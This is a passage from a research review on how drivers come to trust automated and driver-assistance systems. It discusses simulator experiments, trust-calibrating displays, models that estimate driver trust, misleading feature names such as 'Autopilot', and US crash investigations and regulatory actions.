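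Trust cannot be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. People who had just crashed may also have said they trusted the car to explain why they did not act. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes. The setting could also have mattered. Test staff were in the car, and some participants thought a collision in a controlled test would probably not be dangerous. They may have trusted the experimenters as much as the automation.

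A study of adaptive cruise control seems to contradict these results. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) tested 26 people, some of whom already used such a system, in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*. How drivers reacted when it failed depended on their mental model of it, and trust had no effect. The sample was small, and the two findings may also be compatible. The Swedish drivers rated their trust in the car to handle one particular obstacle, which is close to asking whether they expected it to act. A driver can trust cruise control in general and still know that it will not stop for a parked car.

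### What drivers' eyes reveal

Researchers often use gaze as evidence of how much drivers rely on automation. In the first Swedish experiment, where drivers got little instruction and no reminders, 11 of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders ended most of this behaviour in the later experiments but did not prevent the crashes. Researchers therefore cannot tell from gaze whether a driver who is watching the road is ready to act.

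How drivers look at the road may predict crashes better than how much they look at it. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, an analysis of the half hour before the obstacle appeared, found that drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road too little, kept their gaze concentrated on its centre, or responded slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined measures of all three habits was very good at identifying who would crash. Only 21 drivers did, so it needs testing on other people before carmakers rely on it.

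Looking away from the road can also be a way to check the automation. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car with no videos or games. Participants looked longer at a tablet showing upcoming events and how well the car could perceive its surroundings when the car was driving. Someone who studies such a screen may be monitoring the car closely because they doubt it. If trust is measured only by time spent looking at the road, that person would appear to have high trust.

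Drivers also respond later when automation is on. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, people made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the automation than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most were proactive when driving manually. A driver who is not steering also has to take back control, so the delay does not necessarily come from trust.

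Individual differences make gaze even harder to interpret. In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, Tang, Lu and You (2026) measured how much 30 male students trusted automation before they used a simple desktop simulator. This initial trust did not reliably predict how the students' monitoring, hazard detection or reaction times changed between Level 2 and Level 4. The three measures were also almost unrelated, so a student who monitored more did not necessarily react faster or spot hazards better.

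Students who were more trusting of other people tended to trust automation less at the start but reacted more slowly at Level 2. Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency". The evidence doesn't fully support that label, because the result came from one small group of men with an average age of 20, and the researchers tested many possible relationships. Still, the result suggests that a questionnaire given before the first drive is a poor way to identify drivers who will respond late.

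### Five drives and beyond

All the trust ratings described so far, apart from those in Beggiato and Krems's experiment, came from a single session. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports on 45 participants who each made five 25-minute simulated city drives in a Level 2 car, one or two days apart. They could take their hands off the wheel, but the car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any half minute. A phone holder and a tablet with a quiz and videos were within reach.

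In one group, the automation handled every situation until the end. In the other, it sometimes reached a limit and prompted the driver to take over four seconds before it switched off. Drivers' trust depended on these limits as well as on repeated use. Encountering the limits helped drivers calibrate their trust, kept them monitoring the automation and improved how they intervened. Experience can therefore correct trust when drivers often encounter the automation's limits. The groups were recruited for separate studies, so some of the difference between them may reflect who took part.

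At the end, the car failed without warning while its display still showed the automation as active. The researchers saw enough critical responses to call drivers' behaviour alarming, even though the car was monitoring their gaze. Drivers learn from take-over requests that the car has limits, but they may also come to expect a request whenever they are needed, a possibility the researchers had considered before they began. The results favour letting drivers experience the car's limits, but the responses to the silent failure suggest that this alone will not make them safe.

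Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 drivers through ten trips on real roads with adaptive cruise control (*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*). Trust changed most over the early trips and stabilised by the fifth. By the calculation at the start of this section, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after five trips without a failure is still 45% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trips). Drivers' trust can therefore stabilise long before they have enough evidence to justify it.

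Reliance may keep growing after that. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* cites four-week trials on motorway-type roads in which drivers using Level 2 systems became more likely each week to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel. The cars dated from 2017, and newer ones monitor drivers differently. But the trials captured ordinary driving, where a mistake can injure someone. Simulators remove that danger, which could make people more willing to look away or wait to see what the car does.

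Experiments also have to make failures happen far more often than they would on the road. Ebinger's drivers saw two serious failures in 15 minutes, whereas a car that failed once in 1,000 half-hour trips would fail once in 500 hours. Nobody can keep volunteers in a simulator for that long, but researchers could study a large fleet instead. If 2,000 such cars each made two trips a day, about four would fail each day, and recordings from inside the cars could show how closely drivers were watching before their first failure.

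## Do displays in cars calibrate trust or only raise it?

A car's first serious failure may come too late for the driver to learn caution from it, so the driver needs some other sign that the car is about to perform poorly. A display could provide one, and researchers have tried showing drivers four kinds of information. If a given kind calibrates trust, it should lower trust in particular circumstances.

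| Information | Example | When trust should fall |
|---|---|---|
| What the car detects | Outlines around the vehicles and people it has recognised | A pedestrian on the road is missing from the screen |
| What it will do next | A line along its planned path | The line runs straight towards a stopped lorry |
| Why it acts | A voice saying "Obstacle ahead" | There is no obstacle |
| How sure it is | Bars that rise and fall with its confidence | The bars drop |

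Trust should also be high when the car is performing well. As with the explanations given to pilots, an experiment must vary the quality of the automation to show whether a display calibrates trust or only raises it. Several well-known road experiments kept that quality constant.

### Making the limits of cruise control visible

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, did vary it. Their simulated cruise control kept a 1.5-second gap to the vehicle ahead but could use only about a third of the car's braking power. If the vehicle ahead braked too hard, or heavy rain blocked the radar, the gap shrank and the driver had to step in.

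The display was a single yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. It moved down as the time gap shortened, grew taller as a collision came closer and grew wider as the car closed in faster. The shape was a triangle when the car was catching up with the vehicle ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when the other vehicle was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the braking limit. In rain the yellow faded towards grey, and the shape froze whenever the radar lost the vehicle ahead.

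Twenty-four drivers took part, some with the display and some without. Cruise control was available on two of their drives, one with spells of heavy traffic and one with spells of rain. When traffic required harder braking than the system could provide, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently. They had no collisions, while the others had five. Both groups used the system about two-thirds of the time when it was working normally. The display therefore helped drivers intervene when the system fell short, without reducing their use of it when it worked normally.

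The collision count is weaker evidence than the braking times. If each collision was equally likely to happen in either group, all five would fall in the same group about 6% of the time, and one driver may have had more than one collision. Many interventions came late even with the display. Seppelt and Lee sorted them by how dangerous the situation had become, and in the groupings typical of traffic, 16 of 51 interventions with the display were safe, compared with 6 of 37 without it.

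The display made no significant difference in the rain. Drivers tended to switch cruise control off when it rained, so they experienced few radar failures. They could also see the rain, and perhaps didn't need a display to make them doubt the system. A frozen shape on the display is also easy to mistake for a steady gap. Similarly, some airline pilots took minutes to notice that symbols had vanished from an instrument.

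Seppelt and Lee measured reliance but did not ask about trust. The display also helped people keep a steadier distance when they drove by hand, with no automation to trust, so part of its benefit must have come from better information about the vehicle ahead.

### Showing how sure the car is

In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested a more direct display of confidence, with seven bars in the instrument cluster. According to a summary by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues in *Automation Transparency*, drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road at other tasks, but took over faster when they had to. This is good if the bars are accurate, because drivers can save their attention for the moments when they are needed.

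A display that shows the car's confidence could make a driver less safe if it misses too many failures. Suppose a car fails 20 times, and a driver with no display happens to be watching during half of them. She is unprepared for ten failures. Another driver watches only when the display shows low confidence. If it does so before 15 of the 20 failures, he is unprepared for five. If it does so before only eight, he is unprepared for 12 and would have been safer without the display.

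In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed some drivers a symbol of an uncertain face in unclear situations. Every driver experienced both high and low reliability. When the automation failed, drivers shown the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also knew more about the system's fallibility and trusted the automation more.

A car with a symbol that reveals its weaknesses can deserve that extra trust, because the warning makes it safer to use than an otherwise identical car without one. But a higher overall trust rating does not show that drivers trusted the car less when the face appeared. To find that out, researchers have to ask drivers about their trust repeatedly as conditions change.

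Kunze and colleagues tested an animated heartbeat display with 34 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. The car drove along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes, in visibility that varied between 90 and about 1,000 metres, while the drivers did a visual search task on a tablet. One group saw the heartbeat in the instrument cluster and the other did not. It ran at 50 beats per minute in clear conditions and 140 in the thickest fog. The drive ended in thick fog, where the car issued a take-over request seven seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle.

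| | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as visibility changed | Fell in fog, rose in clear conditions | Did not vary with visibility |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first response | 2.1 s | 2.4 s (difference not significant) |

Drivers with the heartbeat display also looked at the road more as the fog thickened, and knew more about the traffic around them. Those without it could see the same fog, and the researchers had told them that automated driving can fail, but neither their trust nor their attention changed significantly. This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that a car display can make trust rise and fall with conditions.

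The study leaves open how well drivers' trust was calibrated. The car drove without a fault in every level of fog until the final request, so drivers couldn't check whether a heartbeat of 110 meant the car was slightly or much less reliable. They may have just converted the number on the screen into a trust rating. A further experiment could vary the displayed heartbeat independently of the fog for some drivers. If their trust still followed the heartbeat, a display would calibrate trust only as well as engineers had matched it to the car's actual reliability.

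How researchers ask about uncertainty may matter too. In *Dissociating certainty and uncertainty for passengers of autonomous vehicles*, Franssen, van der Spek and Martens (2026) had 1,437 people watch each of ten short videos of a driverless car twice. On one viewing, people rated how certain they would feel about the car's next lane change, and on the other, how uncertain. When certainty was ten points higher, uncertainty was only 3.2 points lower. The researchers conclude that the two are partly independent, so a display might reduce uncertainty without increasing certainty as much.

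The averages suggest a closer relationship between certainty and uncertainty. For each of the ten videos, the two means add up to between 94 and 102 on scales of 0 to 100, where exact opposites would add up to 100. Inconsistent answers from individuals could explain much of the weaker link.

### Announcing what the car does and why

An uncertainty display shows drivers when to be careful but not what the problem is, which a spoken message can explain. Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested such messages on 64 students in *Why did my car just do that?* (2014). The students drove a 12 km simulated course in a car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard how the car was about to act ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and the rest heard nothing.

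The researchers measured trust with an index of how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. It averaged 24.3 among students who heard the reason and 21.4 among those who did not. The difference is modest, and the index is only partly about trust, since a driver can find a car dominant without trusting it.

The messages also affected steering, which was still the driver's job. Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the car's action made drivers feel that the car was in charge. Running over the road edge was the only one of six measures of safe driving on which the groups differed, so the result needs repeating.

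The best-known drawback found in this experiment is also uncertain. Koo and colleagues report that students felt most negative when they heard both messages, and they blame information overload. But they say higher scores mean more positive feelings, and the supposedly unhappiest group scored 15.6 while the happiest scored 11.8. Either the scale or the conclusion seems to be reversed.

Because the automatic braking did not vary in quality, the experiment could show only whether giving reasons raised acceptance. A test of calibration would include some false reasons, such as "Obstacle ahead" on an empty road. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* also emphasizes approval. It reports four experiments, two of them in a real car on public roads, in which advance alerts eased anxiety and increased trust. Drivers wanted short messages and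 could not process several at once.

Explanations can lower trust as well as raise it. *Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared fuller explanations, simple ones and none. When people thought a situation was risky, they trusted the car least with the fullest explanation and most with none, and the pattern reversed when they thought the risk was low. This could be calibration if the car was less capable in the risky situations, but perceived risk does not measure capability.

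In their online study of 206 people, Tanevska and colleagues found that the amount of information a car shared significantly affected trust and comfort. In one scenario, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street before a school came into view from behind some trees. A driver who could not see the school would need an explanation. But the car was right to slow down, and participants judged still images without driving. To learn whether the explanation calibrated trust, researchers would also need to test a car that slowed down for a school that was not there.

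### Showing what the car detects and plans

Many cars now draw the traffic around them on a screen. *From Black Box to Transparency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared three levels of displayed information. Twenty-nine people took three simulated drives of up to three minutes each, with the car driving itself. In the "black-box" version they saw only the road. The standard version added speed and navigation on a central screen. The enhanced version also projected the car's path onto the windscreen and showed its camera views, laser measurements and labels for what it had recognised.

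The researchers based their conclusions about trust on questions about how useful the system was. Their paper is inconsistent about which version did best. In the detailed results, average usefulness was 3.1 out of 5 for the black box, 4.3 for the standard version and 3.6 for the enhanced one, but the abstract and discussion say the enhanced version scored highest. The abstract also reports a 28.5% improvement that does not match any of those averages. The safest reading is that people found some information more useful than none.

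Participants' behaviour did not change significantly. About 38% braked at least once with the black box and with the standard display, and 28% did so with the enhanced one. The car was equally competent throughout, so even a clear drop in braking would not have shown whether people would still intervene when necessary.

The projected path also gave drivers little warning. It extended ten metres ahead, which a car covers in 1.8 seconds at 20 km/h and in about a third of a second at motorway speed. Seeing the line bend around an obstacle might reassure a driver, but if the line did not bend, the driver would have almost no time to react.

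Information about what the car has detected and plans to do could matter most to drivers like those on the Swedish test track, who saw an obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it. A screen could have shown them that the car had not recognised the rubbish bag, but they would have had only about three seconds to notice that it was missing from the display. Marking the unrecognised area might work better, if the car can at least tell that something is there.

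Some evidence suggests that people can use such cues. In an experiment by Dikmen, people watched driving videos and adjusted their trust better when augmented-reality graphics gave them information about the automation. However, they were not in the car and did not have to take over driving.

### Trust in warnings that come at the wrong time

Drivers can also learn how accurate a system is without a display of its confidence. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, tested this with 36 people in a simulated roundabout. The car warned them of imminent crashes, but not always at the intended moment. The timing errors were small for one group and larger for the other.

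Trust rose over time in the group with small errors and fell in the group with large ones. Large errors also made driving less safe. Because the researchers varied the system's accuracy, this is evidence that trust moved in the right direction. It is stronger evidence that trust follows observed reliability than that displays calibrate trust, since no screen told drivers how accurate each warning was likely to be.

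The roundabout was a good place to learn how far to trust the warning, because drivers found out within seconds whether another car arrived when the warning indicated. A driver whose automation fails once in 1,000 trips gets no such feedback, so a display of uncertainty could still provide information that experience cannot.

### What the information costs

A display can help only if drivers look at it, and looking takes attention from something else. Drivers in Kunze and colleagues' experiment spent about 12% of their viewing time on the heartbeat display before the take-over request. They reported significantly more effort than the other group and solved fewer search tasks, even in clear conditions, when the car needed no help. Several complained that they had to keep checking the display for changes.

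This matters more at Level 2 automation than at Level 3. At Level 3, checking the display mostly takes time from work or entertainment, but at Level 2 the driver could miss a hazard during any glance at the screen. The heartbeat's benefit at Level 3 is therefore not enough to justify the same display at Level 2.

Displays can distract drivers less by showing nothing until the automation needs attention. Seppelt and Lee argue against relying on this approach alone, because drivers who see only alarms never learn how the system normally behaves as it approaches a limit. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can notice out of the corner of an eye. They also cite evidence that people who monitor a visual display for a long time begin to miss changes. A display that keeps drivers alert for 20 minutes may therefore have little effect after months of quiet motorway trips.

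### Displays that adapt to the driver

Another way to limit the cost is to give each driver only the information that he or she needs. An adaptive display would work in a loop:

1. The car estimates the driver's trust from behaviour, such as how often the driver looks up or switches the automation off.
2. It compares that estimate with how well it can handle the road ahead.
3. If trust is too high, it makes its uncertainty more prominent or asks the driver to watch. If trust is too low, it shows what it has detected and how it plans to respond.
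4. It observes the driver again and revises the estimate.

Engineers have made most progress on the first step. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, describe a driver's trust from one second to the next with a simple equation:

T(k + 1) = aT(k) + bd(k) + c

T(k) is trust at second k, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number a is the share of trust that carries over to the next second. The road's complexity, d, is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, so b is the effect of the construction zone, and c is a constant that pushes trust up or down. Two more equations of the same form describe perceived risk and mental workload. The model then predicts that a driver will use the automation if at least one of these conditions holds:

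- trust is above the driver's personal threshold
- perceived risk is below its threshold
- workload is above its threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.98, b is −0.006 and c is 0.015. Trust settles at 0.75 on an ordinary road and drifts towards 0.45 in a construction zone. If the driver's trust threshold is 0.60, and neither risk nor workload gives her a reason to keep the automation on, she will switch it off after 35 seconds in the zone. If the zone lasts a minute, she will switch it back on about 17 seconds after leaving it.

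Under this rule, a driver switches the automation off only if all three conditions have failed, so the car can infer that her trust is no higher than her threshold. If she leaves it on, she may trust it, or she may distrust it but be too busy to drive. Overtrust is therefore harder than distrust to detect from whether she uses the automation.

Jeevanandam and Jain tested the model on 16 people in a driving simulator, who rated their trust, risk and workload whenever the car stopped at certain junctions. Fitted to each person's whole drive, the model correctly described whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model predicted no switching at all for three of those 13, and it was right 100% of the time for two of them because they never switched.

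As a harder test, the researchers took the seven drivers whom the model had described best, fitted it to the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy averaged 71% but ranged from 36% to 100%. It exceeded 80% for four drivers and was below 50% for two. A display that adapted to those two based on these predictions could easily have given them the wrong information.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) later improved their method in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*. The new version calculates a range of possible values for trust, risk and workload instead of a single best guess. New ratings and the driver's decisions about whether to use the automation narrow the range. In a study of 20 drivers, the new version predicted reliance 15 to 60 seconds ahead better than a particle filter, a standard method that tracks many weighted guesses. The advantage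 was clearer at longer intervals.

It still depends on drivers rating their own trust from time to time. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by predicting trust in their roundabout warnings from the car's movements and facts about the driver, and their predictions were 86% accurate. How impressive that is depends on the mix of ratings, because if 80% were high, a model that always predicted high trust would be right 80% of the time.

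Less work has gone into comparing trust with capability. In both of Jeevanandam and Jain's experiments, the automation was completely reliable, but drivers did not know this. The model could predict whether drivers would switch it off in a construction zone, and a personal threshold shows how close a driver is to taking over, but neither shows whether the driver should.

The car also has to detect when it has reached its limits, and a car that has failed to recognise a stopped lorry may not detect the problem. If it does, it could simply warn every driver. Adapting warnings to a driver's trust is worthwhile only if it spares some drivers an unnecessary warning without leaving others unprepared. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest, for example, giving a take-over request earlier to a driver whose trust is far above the threshold. They left the effects of changing requests or displays for future work,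 so their results support estimating trust but not yet acting on the estimate.

### Assistants that talk

A conversational assistant could explain a manoeuvre, ask whether the driver has seen the roadworks and choose its next message based on the answer. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that this makes it harder to tell what the driver trusts. The same voice may recommend a route, explain a hazard and help to hand over control, and it may remember earlier conversations. These functions then seem less distinct, although the car may be excellent at one and poor at another.

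Trust researchers would call the danger a loss of functional specificity, in which trust in one function spreads to others. A driver who has received good directions for months might become readier to let the car steer through roadworks. After a driving error, a fluent apology might restore the driver's trust before engineers have corrected the fault. Feng presents these effects as possibilities for researchers to test, and notes that drivers may instead keep the functions apart, following the assistant's directions but refusing to let it handle a difficult manoeuvre.

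Conversation also changes the behaviour a car would use to estimate trust. Feng imagines a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." He may have understood the situation, or he may only be cooperating. If the car counts the glance as a sign of alertness, it is partly measuring the effect of its own request. Asking which lane is open would better test his understanding, but with seven seconds' notice, as in Kunze's experiment, a four-second exchange would leave three seconds to take over.

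Feng proposes varying the quality of a car's advice separately from the quality of its driving. In the simplest version, the car would give good or poor directions and drive well or poorly, with different drivers getting each of the four combinations. If drivers watched the road less when the directions were good, however badly the car drove, they would be basing their trust in its driving on its directions. Feng recommends measuring trust by what people later delegate to the car and how they monitor it, because they may rate a pleasant assistant highly whatever they think of its driving.

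## Should road automation be standardised as cockpits are?

Pilots who change aircraft find warnings in red, cautions in amber and the autopilot's mode in a familiar place, whereas drivers who pick up a hire car may find steering assistance with an unfamiliar name, switch and symbol. Copying the cockpit may only partly help drivers, because common displays in aviation did more to help pilots recognise alerts than to clear up confusion about modes, and the pilots who benefited had already qualified on the aircraft.

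### Pilots qualify on the aircraft, but drivers can borrow the car

| | Airline cockpit | Private car |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Selected, trained and regularly retested | Anyone with an ordinary licence |
| Knowledge of the model | Separate qualification for each aircraft type | No requirement |
| Urgent warnings | Crews rehearse the response in a simulator | Most drivers have never practised one |
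| Second person | Another pilot monitors | Usually nobody |
| Changes to automation | The airline normally briefs or retrains crews | An update may arrive overnight |
| Incident reports | Include events that ended harmlessly | Mostly crashes |

For many drivers, the closest thing to an instructor is a salesperson. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes blind interviews with salespeople for six car brands around Boston. The quality of their explanations varied widely, and many explained safety-critical systems inadequately or wrongly. Someone who borrows the car may get no explanation at all.

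Pilots, like drivers, may have only seconds to respond to a warning. The collision avoidance system TCAS gives pilots five seconds to begin responding, and early terrain warning systems sometimes alerted them only a few seconds before impact. Pilots can cope because they have rehearsed the manoeuvre each warning requires. A driver at 75 mph covers about 100 metres in three seconds, and has to work out what the car has missed before choosing whether to brake or steer. A standard alarm would help the driver notice the problem but would not provide a practised response.

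Software updates can also make a driver's experience out of date. In July 2023 the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2023), wrote to Tesla about a new configuration of Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. The configuration let drivers use Autopilot for extended periods without being prompted. A driver who had learned to rely on the prompts would have had to learn to do without them. If an update changes how a car handles stopped vehicles, a thousand trips with the old software are weak evidence of how the car will handle them now.

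People in aviation also learn from mistakes that did no damage, because pilots report them. NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, concludes that the resulting database is probably incomplete. Carmakers do not always find out about a crash. The NTSB learned of one BlueCruise crash after 19 days and of the other after 30. If investigators can take that long to learn of a fatal crash, they are unlikely to hear of a driver who misread a symbol and corrected the mistake in time.

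### What drivers read into a name

Feature names would be the easiest thing to standardise. Researchers at the University of Utah found that carmakers gave similar names to features that did different things, which confused even drivers who thought they understood them. "Lane keeping" might mean that the car steers continuously, steers only when the driver drifts out of the lane, or only sounds a warning. A driver who expects continuous steering and gets only a warning could leave the road.

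Names can also make systems sound more capable than they are. In *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association AAA, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports on a telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Interviewers asked about Level 2 systems by name, without saying who made them. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, each driver answered questions about two of five names, chosen at random. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for ProPilot Assist and 27% for Super Cruise. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, and 3% with the other systems.

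About 800 people would have answered for each name, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* concludes that the name "Autopilot" signals to drivers that they can look away and think about other things. Reputation may also have contributed, since Autopilot was already famous in 2018 and some people must have known which company made it. The ranking was also the wrong way round, so the names encouraged overtrust in Autopilot and distrust of Super Cruise. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads and watched their eyes with a camera, while Autopilot required them to apply force to the wheel from time to time.

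In an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, Singer and Jenness taught 90 people to use the same system, Super Cruise, in a Cadillac with its logos hidden. Half learned about it as "AutonoDrive", from material that emphasised its capabilities and convenience, and half as "DriveAssist", from material that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false. Everyone then drove about 31 miles of motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat. Global Fleet Management's *ADAS systems inflate automated driving capabilities to users AAA finds* reports some of the participants' answers.

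| Drivers who said | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| The name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% | 11% |
| They would feel more comfortable eating while driving with it | 65% | 27% |
| They would feel more comfortable using a handheld phone with it | 45% | 13% |

Nearly everyone in both groups knew they had to keep watching the road. But people who had learned about AutonoDrive kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for more of the drive, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a summary of the experiment. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. More of them believed the car could avoid vehicles at its sides, although all the training material said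 it could not.

The experiment shows that presentation can change how much drivers rely on a system, as well as their opinion of it, even when the facts are the same. It cannot show how much the name mattered, because the name and the emphasis changed together. Researchers could test the name's effect by giving some drivers the cautious material under the ambitious name, and others the reverse.

Other results count against relying on experience or training. Many differences between the groups persisted after the drive, and some grew. Participants tended to become more confident with use, including about situations the system could not handle. Those who had received a demonstration in the car found it more useful than a booklet or video, but they were the least likely to respond promptly when the system handed back control. A demonstration in which the system works well may teach people how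 to use it but also make them trust it too much.

Singer and Jenness also describe a German simulator study by Moritz Körber and colleagues that varied only how drivers were introduced to a Level 3 car. Drivers who read material meant to promote trust looked away from the road more, took over more slowly in a critical situation and were more likely to crash than those who read material meant to lower trust.

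### California and the name "Autopilot"

The word "autopilot" comes from aviation, where pilots know they must keep monitoring the aircraft. In 2017, Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, worried that drivers might take the name to mean they didn't need to pay attention at all.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla in November 2023 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A judge found the names misleading after a hearing in July 2025, and the DMV adopted that finding in December, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and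 gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) quotes Tesla's reply that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". The lack of complaints doesn't show that customers weren't misled, because people who overestimate a car that has not yet failed don't know they have anything to complain about.

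Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid suspension. Tesla also discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States and Canada, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026). But it sued to overturn the false advertising ruling, and heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla considers itself unfairly portrayed as a fraud. The case shows that a regulator can use ordinary advertising law to get a name changed, but it took more than two years and settled the question for one company in one state.

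Many people in the industry think the problem is wider. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) describes a July survey by Economist Enterprise of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Thirty per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds believed that advertising overstated what the systems could do. These figures reflect opinions rather than crash data. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey and may have an interest in the finding that mechanical faults are not the main concern.

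### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

Crash investigations are a better guide to which problems a standard could solve. NHTSA closed an early investigation of Autopilot without identifying a safety-related defect trend, noting that Tesla had begun to withdraw the system from drivers who ignored its alerts. The agency reached a different conclusion in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), after examining 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 because Autopilot was not in use, the other driver was at fault, the data were insufficient or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

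| What happened | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 | 31% |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off its steering | 111 | 24% |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. NHTSA concluded that drivers were led to trust Autopilot because it did so much and was so easy to switch on, but that its checks on them were weak. The result was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings and reduce confusion about modes. When NHTSA closed the investigation the following April, it opened another to assess whether the recall had worked.

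NHTSA inferred the drivers' expectations mainly from their behaviour, along with experts' assessments of the cars. Some of the 211 drivers may have known the car's limits and looked at a phone anyway. The figures also do not show whether Autopilot crashes more often than people do, which would require knowing the distance driven with and without it.

The three groups need different remedies. Drivers who weren't paying attention needed something to draw their attention back to the road. Disabling automatic steering on slippery roads could have prevented some of the second group, whatever the driver thought of the system. The third group is the best argument for a standard interface, because those drivers seem not to have known that they were steering.

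### What a common interface could fix

Even drivers with long experience can make this mistake. In Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years describes bending down for his phone because he wrongly thought the car was driving itself. The car veered into oncoming traffic.

BlueCruise could also confuse drivers. It has a hands-free mode for certain mapped motorways and a mode in which the driver must hold the wheel, each with its own icon. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in the hands-free mode, the car switches to the other one. As with the Boeing 737-300's autopilot, the mode can change without the operator requesting it.

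A standard could give every car the same signals for the few things a driver has to know:

- You are driving.
- The car is steering, but you must watch the road.
- You may look away.
- Take over now.

Car makers could give each automation message the same symbol and colour in every car, and the same sound if it is urgent, much as they already use red lights for serious faults. They could also give each automated function one plain name. Someone in a hire car would then have less to learn, and a driver with two cars would be less likely to confuse their systems.

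It is uncertain how much safer standardisation would make people. Airline pilots missed many mode changes even though they had years of training and the mode labels were always in the same place. When a car stops steering itself, it therefore needs to alert the driver with a sound or vibration as well as a new icon.

Mode symbols also cannot show a limit that applies while the system is working normally. According to the NTSB, Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for stationary vehicles it had never detected moving. Ford was concerned that the sensors might mistake signs or bridges for cars and make the car brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual warned of limitations in general but did not mention this one. A driver at 70 mph would have seen an icon correctly showing that BlueCruise was on.

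### What the rules require

Two UN regulations are the closest road equivalent to the cockpit rules. They apply in countries that have adopted them under a 1958 agreement. These countries include EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not the United States or China.

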